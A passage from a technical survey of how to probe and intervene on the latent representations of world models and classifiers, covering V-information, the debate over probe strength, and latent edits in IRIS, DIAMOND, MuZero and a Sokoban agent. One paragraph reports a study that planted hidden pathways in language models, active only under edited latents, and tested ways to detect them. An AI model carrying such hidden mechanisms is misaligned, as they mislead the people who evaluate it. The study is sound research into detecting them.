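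Xu and colleagues give encrypted messages as a more extreme case. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can use practically none of it. Decryption makes the information usable, so computation can create V-information even though it can't create mutual information. A predictor also creates V-information when it computes where the ball will be.

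V-information also makes the comparison with the average frame precise. Xu and colleagues showed that, for linear decoders with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information equals the variance the decoder explains. The same calculation works for any family of squared-error decoders, because $-\log f$ is then the squared error up to a constant. The V-information is therefore how much the family's best decoder improves on the average frame. This value depends on the pixel scale and the decoder family, so it is useful mainly for comparing latents decoded in the same way.

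Information that a decoder extracts perfectly may still have almost no effect on the model. Take the latent $(x, y/100)$, where $x$ and $y$ are now the ball's coordinates in pixels. A decoder only has to multiply the second number by 100. But a planner that compares latents by squared distance, as LeWorldModel's does, minimises

$$(x - x^*)^2 + \frac{(y - y^*)^2}{10{,}000}$$

where the stars mark the goal. An error of 10 pixels in height then costs as much as an error of 0.1 pixels sideways, so the planner practically ignores height. LeWorldModel's Gaussian loss term works against such unequal scales, but other models may not have one.

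### The debate about probe strength

Usable information depends on which decoders are allowed, so researchers disagree about how powerful those decoders should be. The debate started with probes for language models, but the arguments also apply to image decoders.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for the strongest probe available. Suppose a probe $q$ predicts a property $T$ from a representation $R$. Its average log loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, so

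$$I(T; R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, we don't need to ask whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has just learned the task, because the probe can only succeed by using information in the representation.

But by the same argument, a perfect probe would be uninformative, because it would extract everything the input contained and give the same score to every encoder that keeps its inputs distinct. The paper compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, a probe reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In six of eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText, and sometimes slightly worse. With perfect probes, BERT could never do worse, because its vectors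 also identify the word. The paper attributes this result to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and suggests that research should focus on how easy information is to extract.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the case for simple probes. Their supporters worry that a complex probe will compute features that the network never uses. If a linear probe succeeds, later layers could at least obtain the feature with little computation.

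Even so, a simple probe can find features that the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes on a language model's vectors and removed the directions the probes found. Removing a property with a high probe score didn't necessarily harm the model's predictions much. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a grammatical property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

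A successful linear probe may also mislead us about how the model organises its latents. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained a network to report the underlying factors of its inputs, with and without a penalty on the weights of its readout. Both versions decoded the factors equally well, but the factors' directions accounted for most of the variation in the representation only with the penalty.

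Belinkov recommends choosing the method to suit the question. A powerful decoder is better for finding out whether the information is present, because if it fails, the decoder is less likely to be the reason. A probe meant to test whether the model could easily use the information should resemble the part of the model that would use it. For example, if a value network has one hidden layer, a probe with one hidden layer is a reasonable choice. Reporting the error for several sizes of decoder addresses both questions, but it can't show whether the model uses the information the decoders extract.

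### Perfectly readable and completely ignored

The extended classifiers in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, whose final layer ignored the added numbers, are one case of a general construction. It divides a classifier into a representation $h$, which turns an image into a vector, and a head $c$, which turns the vector into an answer. For any extra information $q(x)$, the extended classifier is

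$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u)$$

The new classifier gives the same answer as the old one for every image, because $c^q(h^q(x)) = c(h(x))$.

The paper tried this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, by appending 39 attributes that the classifier was not trained to predict. This raised the probes' average AUC by 0.137, from about 0.863 to 1.000, so they could identify all 39 attributes perfectly. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) None of the classifier's answers changed. On OfficeHome, a set of images from several visual domains, appending the domain raised a probe's accuracy from 66.7% to 100%, again without changing any answers.

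The unchanged answers follow from the construction, so the experiment only illustrates a theorem. Under this theorem, a classifier's behaviour settles a question about its representation only if that question has the same answer for every permitted pair of $h$ and $c$ that produces the behaviour. Conversely, a perfect readout of an attribute doesn't show that the attribute affects any of the classifier's answers.

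The same construction works for MuZero. Someone could append the Pong score to its latent, have the predictor carry it along separately, and make the reward, value and policy networks ignore it. A decoder would draw every digit correctly, but MuZero would play exactly as before. In LeWorldModel, the added score would interfere with planning. The planner measures distance across the whole latent, so it would compute a larger distance to a goal image with a different score.

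Networks not altered in this way can also perform about equally well while differing in what a probe can read from them. The paper used five methods to train classifiers to distinguish water birds from land birds, each shown against a background of water or land. Average accuracy ranged only from 87.7% to 89.0%, but a probe's accuracy in identifying the background ranged from 82.1% to 89.3%. The two methods with the least readable backgrounds also had the lowest accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, about 55%, compared with 59 to 63% for the others. A less readable background therefore did not make the classifiers more robust to it. The results varied by 8 to 12 points between training runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

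### Changing the latent and checking the consequences

To find out whether a model uses a feature, a researcher can change the feature in the latent and see what the model does. If a linear probe estimates the ball's height as $w \cdot z + b$, the edit

$$z' = z + \Delta\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

raises that estimate by exactly $\Delta$ pixels. The researcher then runs the model from $z'$ and compares its predictions with what would happen if the ball really were $\Delta$ pixels higher. In a simulator, it is possible to move the ball and record the true outcome.

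Decoding $z'$ immediately doesn't test the model, because only the decoder has processed the change. Decoding a later step of the rollout is better, but the predictor may simply pass the change along, especially if it adds its input to its output, as EfficientZero's does. The most convincing evidence is an appropriate consequence, such as the ball bouncing at a different step or the predicted reward becoming negative because the ball now misses the bat.

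### Probes and interventions in IRIS and DIAMOND

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied probes and interventions to two world models for Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens, each chosen from 512 codes, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens that follow. These tokens can hold at most 16 × 9 = 144 bits per frame, so some loss is unavoidable. DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion network. Both models learn from pixels, so neither is decoder-free, but the same tests would work on a decoder-free model.

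Zhang collected 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, took the true positions and scores from each game's memory, and trained linear and non-linear probes on every layer. The table shows the best results for Breakout as $R^2$, the share of variation explained. A value of 1 means the probe predicts perfectly, and a negative value means it does worse than always guessing the mean.

| Probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
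|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, non-linear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, non-linear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

In Pong, linear probes did better on the ball, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

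The paddle and the game score are as easy to read from raw pixels as from the models, so high probe scores for them are weak evidence of anything the models learned. The ball is much easier to read from the models. But a failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing. The ball is visible in the frame, so the raw pixels contain its position, but the probe couldn't learn to extract it from 10,000 examples. Similarly, in one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a non-linear probe scored 0.91.

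Zhang intervened on IRIS in Breakout by shifting the latents in layer 5 along the probes' directions. Zhang measured how much the next-token predictions changed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The correlation between the KL divergence and the size of the shift was 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

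The measurement doesn't establish that much, because a random direction could produce the same result. The KL divergence is zero without a shift and never negative, so for small shifts it grows roughly with the square of the shift in almost any direction that affects the output. If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between the size of a shift and its square is about 0.97. Comparing the probe's direction with random directions of the same length would show whether the ball's direction has an unusually large effect. Even a large effect would not show that the predicted ball moved to the right place, since the KL divergence measures only how much the prediction changed.

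At a shift of 40 units, the change was about 16 times larger for the paddle than for the ball (0.033 compared with 0.002). Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. However, a 40-unit shift in the latent may move the two objects different distances on the screen, and the paddle covers more pixels than the ball. Moving both by the same number of pixels, as in the edit above, would give a fairer comparison. Zhang also calls shifts along a single direction a coarse intervention.

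### An intervention that checks the agent's actions

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent's actions changed in the intended way. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. The agent is a network with no separate world model, but linear probes could predict its future moves from its internal state. The paper adapted some of its probes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which had also steered such a network by editing its plans.

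Taufeeque and colleagues altered the network's state just enough to change a probe's prediction, then counted how often the agent's behavior matched the new prediction. The table compares this rate with the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score (out of 100) | Agent acted as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
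| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but editing along it had slightly less effect. Only the box directions strongly influenced what the agent did. A decoder that drew all four kinds of prediction onto the board would make them look about equally important.

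The network often did not push a box into an obvious dead end when an edit directed it there, so a failed edit did not always mean that the network was not using the box directions. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a dead end, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%.

### What can go wrong with interventions

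An edit can be too weak to change anything or so strong that it disrupts the model. In the Sokoban network, strong edits could make the agent act at random. Editing only the current square also left contradictory information about the plan in other squares, which may explain why some edits failed.

Removing a feature has a different problem, because the latent may contain it in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed the direction found by a linear probe from a network's latents. In the cases it reports, this harmed the network's performance more than removing any of 200 random directions along which the latents varied about as much, but a new probe could still find the feature. If removing one direction has no effect, the model may therefore be using another. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read the constraints of a Sudoku puzzle from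 a model's state, but removing the probes' directions had only small effects, similar to those of removing random directions. The model didn't depend on those particular directions, but it may have used the constraints in another form.

An edit can also create a latent that the encoder would never produce. If the left bat always follows the ball, moving only the ball in the latent represents a situation that never occurs in the game. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all normal latents lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from its centre. Such a latent is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can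 activate connections that the model never uses on real inputs, and these may even produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied that danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt but could respond to edited latents. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest normal latent identified these interventions with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A better test was to limit the activity of later layers to its normal range and measure how much of the answer remained. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside that range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

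These pathways were artificial. In unmodified versions of GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range, but some interventions in the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, looked suspicious. The risk is greatest when a researcher trains the intervention itself to produce the expected answer. On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100% of these trained interventions' successes came mainly from the more detectable kinds of planted pathways.

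Using values from real latents makes unnatural edits less likely. *Reading the Room* (2026) did this in a recurrent world model for a direction that the paper associates with confusion. A state's value along this direction correlated moderately (0.39) with how far the model's rollouts drifted from reality. For each state, the researchers found another real state that was similar in all other directions but had the opposite level of confusion, and copied only its value along the confusion direction. For Pong, a researcher could similarly copy the ball's height from another frame where the bats are in the same places and the score is the same. The resulting combination can still be unrealistic, as the circle example shows, but a close match reduces the risk.

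### Testing MuZero by its value predictions

Another approach is to test the quantities that a model learns to predict, without decoding anything. MuZero's training never asks for a correct picture, so a blurred frame doesn't show that it has failed at its own task. He, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, tested whether its model predicts the right rewards for a given series of actions. Starting from the same state, they added up the real rewards $r$ and the rewards $u$ predicted in a rollout, giving later rewards less weight through a factor $\gamma$ just below 1. The error over $h$ steps is

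$$\left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k \right|$$

They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For the agent's own way of playing, errors were close to zero over short rollouts but grew steadily as rollouts got longer, even within the 5 or 10 steps covered by training.

The errors were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better strategies the same agents learned later. That limits planning, because a search can't identify a better strategy if the model predicts the wrong rewards for it.

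He and colleagues then let the agents plan without the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that the results depended more directly on the model. Unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Planning guided by the policy did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Guidance seems to help partly because the policy keeps the search near familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

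A decoder's score on recorded actions could easily miss this weakness, as with LeWorldModel's two-level planner. But a value error doesn't show what went wrong. The predictor may have lost information about the ball, or it may have kept that information while the reward network misjudged what would happen. Decoding the same rollouts, or editing the ball's position in them, could help distinguish these explanations. He and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to versions of MuZero with additional losses, such as a consistency loss.

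Low errors in predicted value also need to be compared with a baseline. In Breakout, the differences between early and late strategies were less clear, perhaps because five steps are too few for them to earn different rewards. If no reward occurs in those five steps, a model that always predicts zero has no error, even if its latents contain no information about the ball.
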